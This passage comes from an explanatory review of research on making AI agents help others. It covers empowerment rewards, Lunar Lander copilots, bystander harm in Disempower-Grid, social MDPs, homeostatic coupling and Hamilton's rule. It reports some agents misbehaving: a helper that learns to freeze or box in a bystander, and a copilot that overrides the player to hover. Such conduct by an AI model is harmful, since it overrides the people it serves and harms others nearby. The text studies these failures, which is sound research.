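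They first tested this in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped the recipient in a corner or in the middle. Only the helper could move the blocks. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For comparison, other helpers inferred the goal from the recipient's moves. Each helper had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the recipient had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The step counts exclude failed trials.

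| Helper | Corner: success (%) | Steps | Middle: success (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is told the goal | 100 | 4.1 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Infers it, two candidates | 100 | 4.4 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Same, true goal not listed | 92 | 4.5 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Infers it, every cell a candidate | 90 | 4.4 | 50 | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100 | 5.2 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, quick estimate | 99 | 8.8 | 100 | 6.7 |

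With a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. Goal inference failed when the helper, mistaken or unsure about the goal, put a block on top of it. The recipient then waited beside the block, so the helper learned nothing new and neither agent made further progress. The empowerment helper avoided this because a block next to the recipient reduces the recipient's options wherever the goal is.

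These helpers failed partly because of how they acted on their beliefs. A helper that counts every cell as a possible goal has not ruled out the true one. If it gave enough weight to the harm of permanently covering a goal, it would put the block on a cell less likely to be the goal, or remove it later. The table therefore compares empowerment with a fairly crude form of goal inference. The Minecraft helper of Laidlaw and colleagues also showed that long lists of goals have become less of an obstacle since 2020.

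The quick estimate in the last row replaces empowerment with the variance of the recipient's final positions. It is fast enough to use while a person is playing, but it depends more on how far apart the options are than on how many there are. In a long corridor, a recipient equally likely to end in cell 1 or cell 10 has a variance of 20.25, while one equally likely to end in any of cells 4 to 7 has twice as many options but a variance of 1.25.

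### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues used the quick estimate in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. The researchers trained two copilots, one with the variance bonus and one without. Each copilot received the player's last 20 inputs and could override the player.

With simulated players, the bonus helped in three cases out of four. The table gives the share of successful landings in percent.

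| Simulated player | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers only left and right | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time without the bonus and 33 percent with it (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the lander, which left the player more time to steer. In the survey, players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). No other difference remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Players also agreed more strongly that they had enough control (4.7 against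 3.6), but with 20 people this difference may be due to chance.

The study supports adding empowerment to a reward more than replacing the reward with it. Neither copilot could observe the flags' positions, but both earned reward in training when the lander came down between the flags. Du and colleagues also found that too large an empowerment bonus made the copilot override the player and hover, since a lander can still go almost anywhere until it touches down.

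### Influence the recipient already uses

Simulating random moves works in a small grid but tells a helper little in a larger world, where most random sequences lead nowhere useful. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore turned to effective empowerment. It measures how much the recipient's actions influence the future under the policies that the recipient and the helper follow at present, instead of under the best possible policy:

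E_eff = E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here a_t is the recipient's action and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later. I is mutual information, the same difference of entropies as in the earlier formula but without the maximum, so options the recipient never uses don't count.

The method learns this quantity from experience, without a simulator. It trains three neural networks, each of which produces a list of numbers. One describes a later state, written ψ(s⁺). Another, φ, describes the present state together with both agents' actions, and the third, φ′, leaves out the recipient's action. Training makes the product of two lists large if the later state really followed from the present one and small if it comes from another recording. The helper's reward is then

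r = [ φ(s, h, a) − φ′(s, h) ] · ψ(s⁺)

where h is the helper's action. Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the later state given what the recipient did, divided by its probability without that information. Suppose that a full soup pot follows 60 percent of the time after the recipient adds an onion, but only 30 percent of the time overall. When the pot does fill up, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If the pot would have filled up anyway, the reward is 0.

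The helper has to see the recipient's actions as well as its states, which is more than Du's helper needs, and it has to learn by trial and error alongside the recipient. In the gridworld with two blocks, the new method reached about the same reward as Du's 2020 method, but more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did clearly better, and Du's method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

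The second test was Overcooked, with a recipient that imitated recordings of human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | 2020 method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Random actions are the right baseline, because neither of the other methods beat them by more than a point in any kitchen, and both did far worse in the cramped room. In these tests, which involved no people, effective empowerment earned 21 to 40 percent more reward than random actions. That is a real gain, but the weak results in the third column are stronger evidence against this particular way of inferring rewards than against goal-based help in general.

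In one episode, the recipient put an onion into an empty pot, and the trained helper added another to the same pot, although a second pot nearby was almost full. A helper rewarded for making soup would probably have finished filling the second pot, but this one was rewarded for increasing the effect of the recipient's choices.

### Whether more options are better options

These methods assume that most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options. If the recipient in the five-cell corridor is equally likely to want any cell, it can reach its goal in two cases out of five while the door is closed, and in all five once the door is open. Opening the door helps in three cases and does no harm in the other two, and the helper can know this without knowing which cell the recipient wants.

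Myers and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. Let J be the recipient's average reward over all the goals it might have. Then, if the helper looks far enough ahead,

√E_eff ≤ (β / e) · J

where β is the recipient's rationality, as in inverse planning, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the recipient is Boltzmann-rational, that every state can be reached, and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is far from true in a kitchen, where a recipient is much more likely to want clean plates on the table than broken ones on the floor. The result is also a lower limit, so a helper that raises empowerment raises what the recipient is sure to get on average, which is not always what it gets.

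An action that helps on average over possible goals can still harm the actual recipient. Somebody may have shut the kitchen door to keep the dog in, and a helper that reopens it adds options but undoes what they did. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child. The couple can then travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Many goals involve giving up options, as landing does in Lunar Lander, and a helper that only maximizes empowerment works against the last step of reaching them.

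A helper that only counts reachable states also ignores evidence about the recipient's goal. Even if the recipient were clearly heading for the table, a helper with time to clear either the way to the table or the way to three empty shelves would choose the shelves. Effective empowerment reduces this problem because it gives weight to the places the recipient's actions tend to lead, so it uses some of the same information as goal inference.

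An option also doesn't help a recipient who is unaware of it. A short online post, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, warns that formal measures of power may be a poor target for an AI to optimise, and imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe. That person would be immensely powerful by any count of reachable states, even if they couldn't tell what the buttons did. A helper that simulates random moves has the same problem, because those moves can lead through doors that the recipient may never notice.

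Finally, these helpers have little reason to finish a job. If the helper lays the table whatever the recipient does, the recipient's actions have no influence on the result. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage, and give the example of a robot that clears a blocked hallway instead of carrying the person down it, so that the person still acts for themselves. Someone who enjoys walking or needs the practice would agree, but someone who only wants to reach the other end might not.

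Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. Their stuck goal-based helpers could have switched to empowerment, moved the block off the goal and let the recipient through. More generally, a helper could keep the recipient's options open until it is confident about the goal, then help pursue it. A helper using the averaging rule behaves similarly when it clears a passage before carrying a plate.

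### Somebody else in the corridor

All the experiments described so far had one recipient, and any other agents were pursuers. But a home or hospital ward has other people in it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander, a person the helper is not there to help but whose surroundings it can change.

The test environment, Disempower-Grid, is a set of gridworlds with walls, movable boxes, a recipient and a bystander. The recipient and bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, in some versions after picking up a key. They don't compete, because both can stand on the goal square at once and neither loses anything when the other arrives. However, they cannot walk through each other, and some hallways are only one cell wide. Both follow a standard path planner. The helper learns with PPO and cannot see the goals. Its reward is one of four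 measures of the recipient's options: empowerment, the variance estimate, discrete choice or entropic choice.

To measure harm, Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's total expected empowerment in two situations, one with a reference helper and one with the trained helper:

D = J_bystander(reference) − J_bystander(trained)

If D is positive, the trained helper has disempowered the bystander. The 2025 experiments compared the trained helper with one that acted at random. To calculate a person's empowerment, the program simulates each possible first move, moves everyone at random for the remaining steps, and records where the person ends up. Empowerment is higher when the final positions depend more on the first move.

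They began with four grids designed by hand:

- In the first, the helper could push and pull boxes next to it. It freed the recipient from a corner by pushing a box into the hallway, where the box shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the recipient just as much. The helper could also have pulled the box back later, but had no reason to.
- In the second, it could only push. It helped the recipient less than in the first grid and harmed the bystander about as much.
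- In the third, it had no body and could move any box, so it could not block anyone by standing in the way. The bystander still lost empowerment.
- In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more often as training went on.

The harm was statistically significant for all four measures in every grid. The helper's reward did not include the bystander, so the freezing must have increased that reward through its effect on the recipient. Presumably a bystander that stands still obstructs the recipient more predictably, so the recipient's position depends more on its own moves.

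Because four hand-made grids cannot show how common such harm is, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the helper could not push the box. This shows that the harm doesn't depend on what the two people want, but all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and bottleneck.

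A revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses layouts from a program that places walls at random and keeps only those in which both people can reach their goals. Empowerment helpers harmed the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of these layouts, depending on the set-up. The program always starts the recipient in a tight spot with boxes around it, so the figures describe how often harm follows when a helper has to move things to free someone, not how often it occurs in typical rooms.

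The revision also tests helpers that know the recipient's goal and are rewarded when the recipient reaches it. These helpers harmed the bystander in 49 to 96 percent of layouts, so leaving out the goal does not cause the problem, although the paper's first version presented it as a weakness of goal-free rewards. Both kinds of helper serve only the recipient and treat everyone else as part of the environment. The goal-based helpers may do more harm because they need only one clear route, whereas a helper that opens up space for the recipient will sometimes open it for the bystander too.

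The revision includes a proof of when the harm must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the recipient's expected empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with another action available at the time. Closing a hallway is a trade-off whenever it leaves the bystander with only some of the places it could otherwise have reached and gives the recipient more influence. If the trained helper takes such actions η more times than the reference helper, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most ε, then

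D ≥ η · δ − ε

If two extra closures each take 0.5 bits from the bystander and compensation returns at most 0.3 bits in total, the bystander loses at least 0.7 bits. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often a helper will learn to make trade-offs. But a designer can use it to check a floor plan for places where the helper can open a way for one person by closing it for another.

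### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment. Suppose that the helper in the hallway has these options, in bits:

| Action | Recipient gains | Bystander gains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Step aside | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A helper that counts only the recipient pushes the box, but one that uses the sum for the recipient and the bystander steps aside. Pushing the box would gain the recipient 0.8 bits and lose the bystander 1.5.

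Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 versions of the first grid where the ordinary empowerment helper had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the versions and did not change significantly in the other 48 percent, which was better than they had expected. The bystander also collected more reward, but the recipient collected significantly less than with the ordinary helper. In one layout that the revision examines more closely, both were still better off than with a helper that acted at random.

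Maximizing the sum does not reliably protect the bystander. If pushing the box had reduced the bystander's empowerment by only 0.5 bits, the sum for that action would have been 1.5, and the helper would have pushed it. With nine bystanders, the recipient's empowerment is only one of ten terms, so the helper may do little for the person it is supposed to help. The helper would also have to know what each person can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in a crowded place.

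Limiting what the helper can do does not easily solve the problem, as the push-only grid showed. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with inferred goals or social norms, so that a helper would avoid, for example, leaving a box in a hallway. They have not tested this. They also leave open how much a recipient should give up for a bystander, which is a question about whose interests the helper serves.

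## Rewards that make an agent help

After the recipient has taken two steps towards the cupboard, the kitchen helper is 88 percent sure that the goal is "set table". It can carry a plate to the table, carry it to the dishwasher, or do nothing. As before, a plate in the right place saves the recipient 4 steps, a plate in the wrong place loses it 8, and carrying takes 1 in effort. What the helper does now depends on how much the recipient's steps count in its own reward. If w is their weight, an action is worth

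w · (expected steps saved for the recipient) − effort

| Weight w | Plate to table | Plate to dishwasher | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | −7.57 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −3.57 | 5.57 | 0 |

The belief is the same in every row, but the best action is to help in the first, do nothing in the second and hinder in the third. Better inference would make the third helper more harmful, since at full certainty the wrong delivery would be worth 7 to it. A small positive w may not be enough to make an agent help. At this belief, the helper carries the plate to the table only if w is above 0.39.

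In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated an agent's prediction of its partner from its concern for the partner's payoff. Their agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Each agent values an action at (1 − λ) times its own expected payoff plus λ times its partner's.

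In a single round with a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 · (1 − λ), so cooperating is better only if λ is above 0.4. With a partner who is sure to defect, λ has to be above 0.2. A better prediction of the partner's choice can therefore move the required concern between 0.2 and 0.4, but cannot reduce it to zero.

Over many rounds, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating with a partner who repays it. In the simulations, though, selfish agents (λ = 0) mostly defected even when they learned to predict their partners. Learning about the partner raised cooperation only modestly in agents that were already close to cooperating. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that copied the agent's last move, so concern is not the only thing that matters.

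### Team, transferred and weighted rewards

An other-regarding reward depends partly on how another agent fares. A designer can give every agent the team's total, give the helper the recipient's reward in place of its own, or combine the two agents' rewards with weights. One formula from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* covers all of these:

R_i′ = s · R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

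Here n is the number of agents and s is the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. At s = 1, every agent is selfish. At s = 1/n, all rewards count equally, so the agents share a team reward. With two agents, s = 0 gives the helper only the recipient's reward. It then has no reason to spare its own effort or finish its own work, which may suit a household robot but not an agent with other work to do.

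The paper looks for the largest s, the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps, at which selfish agents still learn to cooperate. Seven agents first learned to act for themselves, and then shared more and more of their rewards. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing in any patch that the agents strip bare. The group's reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, where an agent counts its own reward two and a half times as much as each other agent's. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The largest s that led to cooperation there was 0.25, where an agent counts its own reward twice as much as each other agent's. One agent became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and was rewarded only through its share of what the others ate.

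A full team reward (s = 0.14) did no better. In a further test, agents trained at these intermediate values did best, and the paper suggests that keeping more of their own reward helps them learn which of their actions led to it. Sharing rewards also brought no gain in a third game. There, eating mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, so a far-sighted selfish agent already eats them.

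These estimates come from five training runs per game, and the training program could read every agent's reward. A helper outside a simulation usually has to estimate the recipient's reward.

### Social MDPs

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, built such an estimate into the reward itself. Their framework, which they presented at a conference in 2021, gives each agent a physical goal, such as watering a tree, and a social goal, which concerns the other agent. With two agents, the reward of agent i is

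R_i^l = r_i + χ_ij · R̃_j^(l−1) − c

where r_i is the reward for i's physical goal, c is the cost of its action, and R̃_j is its estimate of the other agent's reward. The weight χ_ij is the social goal. At +2 agent i helps, and at −1 it hinders, with everything else in the formula unchanged. At 0 it ignores the other agent. (The "large" agent in the mazes of Ullman and colleagues had a similar reward.)

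The level l measures how deeply the agent reasons. An agent at level 0 has only a physical goal. An agent at level 1 infers the other's physical goal but assumes the other has no social goal. An agent at level 2 also infers whether the other is trying to help or hinder, and models it as a level-1 agent. To calculate its own reward, the agent must first calculate the other's reward at the level below, and so on down to level 0, where the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

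Leaving out action costs, one can write the level-2 reward in full by putting the other agent's level-1 reward into the formula:

R_i = r_i + χ_ij · (r_j + χ_ji · r_i) = (1 + χ_ij · χ_ji) · r_i + χ_ij · r_j

| i's weight on j | j's weight on i | i's own goal counts | j's goal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

When two agents want to help each other, each has a second reason to reach its own goal, because its success also raises its partner's reward. An agent that wants to help someone who wants to hinder it has no incentive to reach its own goal, because its success would lower the other's reward. This follows from the formula, but a designer is unlikely to want a household robot to treat a hostile visitor this way.

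In the examples, a yellow robot wants to water a tree and can move a yellow watering can easily, but finds a red one hard to move. When a red robot brings the yellow can towards the tree, a level-1 yellow robot follows behind, while a level-2 robot recognises that it is being helped and goes to meet the red robot. When the red robot keeps the yellow can away, the level-1 robot keeps trying to get it, while the level-2 robot gives up and pushes the heavy red can instead. A recipient can therefore make better use of help if it infers that another agent is trying to help.

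Twelve people rated the robots' social goals in ten videos. The model's estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the older inverse planning model, and the gap came from videos with level-2 agents. The videos favour the model somewhat because the same framework chose the robots' moves. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* also assumes that all agents plan optimally and see everything except one another's goals.

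A sequel, *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), adds competition, coercion and exchange, in which the social term can depend on the other agent's intentions. People recognised the intended interaction in 82 percent of 72 scenes, while the new model did so in 73 percent and inverse planning in 46 percent. According to the paper, the level-1 version is mathematically equivalent to economist David Levine's 1998 model of altruism and spite.

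### Observing a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked whether observing a partner's need is enough to make an agent help. Their agents get reward only from homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state. Each has an energy level and a drive D, which grows as the energy moves away from its ideal level. The reward is proportional to the reduction in the drive:

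r = β · (D_before − D_after)

where β is a constant. In the simplest world, modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, the helper has food and the recipient has none. At each step, the helper eats or passes food to the recipient. Whoever gets the food has high energy afterwards. Otherwise, high energy turns low with probability 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The researchers compared four versions of the helper, with 20 training runs each:

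| Version | Observes recipient's energy | Recipient's drive counts | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no | no |
| Affective | no | yes | yes |
| Full | yes | yes | yes |

In the last two versions, the helper's drive is coupled to the recipient's:

D = D_helper + 0.5 · D_recipient

The drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If only the recipient is low, a helper that passes the food has a one in ten chance of becoming low itself, an expected loss of about 0.29. The helper gets nothing in return unless there is coupling, in which case feeding the recipient also lowers the helper's drive by 1.47, making passing clearly better.

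The affective helper could not see when the recipient was hungry, so it passed food very often. The full helper, which could see this, learned to pass food mainly when the recipient's energy was low. Seeing the recipient's state therefore improved the help once the helper had a reason to give it.

Helping takes more steps in the other two worlds. In one, the helper has to fetch food from one end of a row of five cells and carry it to a recipient stuck at the other end. In the other, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field, and accidents occasionally leave one of them unable to move until its partner feeds it. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. In one episode, an agent fetched food for its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

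In the field, even a selfish agent had some reason to help, because it might need rescuing later. But that reason was weak, because an accident hits a given agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for little more than a third as much as an immediate one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that plan for the long term.

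So far, the simulator has given the helper the recipient's true energy. Yoshida and Man then replaced it with an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from an agent's energy, much as a face might show hunger. Because the helper knows its own energy, it learns to decode its own expressions and then applies the decoder to the recipient's. The table gives the average episode length in the row of cells. "Raw" and "decoded" are the forms in which the helper observes the expression.

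| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw | 356 | 368 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full, raw | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Full, decoded | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A recipient that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the cognitive helpers apparently gave it almost no help. Training the decoder clearly improved the full versions, but for the affective version the confidence intervals overlap.

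Oddly, coupled helpers with an untrained decoder did much better than the cognitive ones. This didn't happen in the simplest world, and Yoshida and Man suspect it has to do with energy being continuous in the row of cells. Perhaps feeding the recipient sometimes lowered even a badly estimated drive. The method depends on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way, which a person and a robot do not.

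### A rescue task with lesions

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested the same point with a small controller built by hand. It doesn't learn. It simulates possible action sequences and scores each by the helper's own predicted internal state. The recipient can affect this score only through coupled distress:

distress = own shortfall of energy + λ · recipient's shortfall

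In a one-step food-sharing task, an exact calculation shows that the helper switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. In the rescue task, the helper starts in the middle of a corridor, with food at the left end and the recipient at the right. It has 18 steps. Without coupling it fetched the food and ate it, whether or not it had access to the recipient's energy. With coupling it carried the food to the recipient and handed it over at step 9. Help left the helper with less energy in both tasks:

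| Task | Helper, uncoupled | Recipient, uncoupled | Helper, coupled | Recipient, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sharing | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor rescue | 0.745 | 0.02 | 0.605 | 0.27 |

Sanyal then damaged parts of the controller, as neuroscientists do with lesions. A sham lesion, which changes nothing important, left the helping intact. The helping stopped in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false value for the recipient's energy. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the loss of helping must come from the coupling.

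Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. When the agents used up energy slowly, the helper rescued the recipient at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards. When they used it up faster, no value up to 1 led to a rescue. The runs were deterministic, so the 64 repetitions of each condition gave identical results and amount to one observation.

Both studies use agents so simple that observation alone was almost certain not to produce help. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, a selfish helper does best by always eating, whatever it knows about the recipient. In Sanyal's controller, setting λ to zero removes the only way the recipient's energy can affect the helper's choice. Sanyal acknowledges this and does not rule out that observation could lead to help in richer systems. A more capable agent might share food because it expects a favour in return, or because it needs the recipient alive for a later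 job.

The studies also don't show that help requires anything like a body. Putting Yoshida and Man's coupled drive into their reward formula gives the helper's own reward plus half the recipient's, which is an ordinary weighted reward. The score used by Sanyal's planner includes the coupled distress as one of its four quantities, so it differs little from a score with a term for the recipient's welfare, though Sanyal stresses that it has no such term. Neither study compared coupling with a plain bonus for the recipient's welfare. The gridworld agents of Yalcinkaya and colleagues held doors open for one another with only a team reward and bonuses for their own tasks.

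The experiments support the view that an agent learns how to help through inference, while its reward determines whether it does. The cognitive helper knew that the recipient was hungry but had no reason to act, whereas the affective helper had a reason to act but had to feed the recipient blindly. Sanyal's coupled helper didn't help at all when it had false information about the recipient's energy.

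### Imagining oneself in the other's place

A weighted reward needs a value for the other agent's situation, which the helper can estimate from its own experience. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that estimates how good its position would be, by its own standards, if it swapped places with the other agent. It then learns from a weighted average of this value and its usual one.

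A test of the method used a robot and a cat that could injure each other. The robot's reward didn't include harm to the cat. Robots that gave more weight to the imagined position injured the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, partly because an uninjured cat remained a danger to them. The method suits this case because injury is bad for both.

Using the helper's own goal to judge what helps another agent can mislead when the other agent wants something different. Suppose the kitchen helper's job is to load the dishwasher, while the recipient is setting the table. The helper's goal favors being near the dishwasher with a stack of plates, so it takes the plates there and treats this as helping.

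In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested a milder version of this problem. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Escape Room, any of five agents can leave and gain 10 points, but only while at least three others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. Some of the agents that estimated others' rewards from their own experience reached the best possible total of 17, as did agents that could read the others' true rewards.

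The researchers then changed Clean Up so that two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The group's total was similar with estimated and true rewards, and the division was more equal with the estimates. But all five agents still valued apples, so the estimates could be wrong only about how much. Mohamed and colleagues note that their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events.

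In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to keep the agent's own task out of the estimate. Their setting comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 0.01 per step. It gets no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats.

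While it learns this task, the agent also learns the values of states and actions under N random reward functions that have nothing to do with the target. It then imagines itself in the other's position and compares its action a with doing nothing:

R_emp = (1/N) · Σ_i [ Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, nothing) ]

Q_i is the value under random reward function i. The agent can fall into a vat itself and get stuck, so it learns from experience that little reward is available there. For a simplified example, suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent can collect the best one within reach. Someone stuck in one state can expect 0.5, while someone who can reach four can expect 0.8. Smashing the vat therefore raises the expected reward of the person inside by 0.3, whatever they want to do next.

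A second term penalises actions that lower these values in the agent's own position, such as breaking an empty vat. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent freed the person.

| Position of the occupied vat | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With R_emp | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest path | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Off to the side | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
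| In a C-shaped layout | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Reached by a detour | 3.5 | 0 | 100 | 99.7 |

In the first row, the agent with only the task reward freed the person almost every time because the vat was in its way, so the other rows are better evidence that R_emp gives the agent a reason to help. The method of Bussmann and colleagues did poorly when a rescue required a detour. The full method was less reliable at avoiding needless damage. It left 99 percent of the vats intact in one of the two worlds with nobody to rescue, but only 67 percent in the other.

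Random rewards keep the agent from assuming that the other agent shares its task, but they rely on the same assumption as choice-based rewards, that more options are better. The method also assumes that both agents have the same abilities, so an agent that can climb stairs would undervalue a ramp for someone who can't. Tong and colleagues give different goals as the main reason for using random rewards, but the person in their tests never moves and has no task, so nothing the agent does could conflict with what that person wants.

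## Helping at a cost to the helper's own goals

So far, the kitchen helper has had no work of its own. Suppose it also has to polish glasses, and that carrying a plate for the recipient would delay the polishing by 3 steps but save the recipient 4. The helper carries the plate if it gives the recipient's steps the same weight as its own, but keeps polishing if it gives them half the weight, because 0.5 × 4 is less than 3.

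### Hamilton's rule

Biologists use the same comparison to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, natural selection favours a costly act if

r · B > C

Hamilton's rule favours helping when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness, or how far they share their genes. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness who feeds her sister's starving cub. This saves one cub and costs her the equivalent of a quarter of a cub, because her own gets less food. With r = 0.5, the weighted benefit is 0.5, which exceeds the cost of 0.25, so the rule favours feeding the cub.

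Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built Hamilton's rule into the rewards of learning agents. Each agent has a "genotype", a list of numbers. Its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff, where h is the share of positions at which their lists match. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Whatever the other player does, cooperating changes an agent's reward by h · b − c, so it is worthwhile when h is greater than c/b.

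The experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible combination of six two-variant genes, and every agent played all the others. An agent could recognise its opponents but could not see their genes, so it had to learn separately how to treat each one. Under Hamilton's rule, if c/b is 0.4, for example, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least three of its six genes. The agents learned to follow this rule, but without the added term they all learned to defect. The result shows that simple learners can find out whom to help without knowing who their relatives are, but it is not independent support for Hamilton's rule, because the reward already contains the rule.

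In a second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. Cooperation was more common in networks where an agent's neighbours mostly had the same genes. These networks resemble populations of animals that stay near their birthplace, where neighbours are often relatives.

These rewards differ from a team reward because every pair of agents has its own weight. Two agents might each share 60 percent of their genes with a third but only 20 percent with each other. If resources were so scarce that only agents with h above 0.5 helped one another, the third agent would have reason to help the other two, but those two would be rivals. Rosseau and colleagues plan to study such groups in a larger survival game.

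### Finding a common unit

Robots have no offspring to count, so a designer has to choose the units for B and C. Suppose that help saves the recipient 4 steps and uses 1 percent of the helper's battery, and that r is 0.4. If the designer measures B in steps, rB is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than C = 1, so the robot helps. If each step takes half a second and the designer measures B in seconds, rB is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the robot doesn't help. The decision depends on an arbitrary choice of units unless r also converts one unit into the other.

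Butler and Egerstedt ran into a subtler version of this problem. Their robots each head for a destination, and any two that come close push each other apart. A robot's steering command immediately changes how fast it approaches its own destination, so Butler and Egerstedt first measured the command's cost as a lost rate of approach. The command affects a neighbour only indirectly, by moving the robot, which changes the push on the neighbour, which then changes the neighbour's speed. The benefit was therefore a change in the rate of approach, and the rule compared something like a speed with something like an acceleration. They solved this by measuring both cost and benefit at the level of acceleration.

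In place of shared genes, they use the relative importance of the two robots' tasks:

r = (importance of the recipient's task) / (importance of the helper's task)

The ratio of the recipient's task importance to the helper's can be greater than 1, unlike genetic relatedness. If the recipient's task is twice as important, the helper should accept a loss of almost 2 to give the recipient a gain of 1. In one simulation, two robots had to swap places, and the one with the less important task backed away from its destination until they could pass each other.

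In another simulation, one of eight robots had an importance of 1,000,000, another had 1,000, and the other six had 1 each. The rest changed course to avoid holding up the most important robot. Butler and Egerstedt prove that under their rule, total progress towards the goals outweighs any retreat when each robot's contribution is weighted by its importance. But with weights this unequal, the total depends almost entirely on one robot, so the proof guarantees very little to the six least important robots. The rule also accounts for only the immediate effect of a command, and the paper leaves planning ahead to future work.

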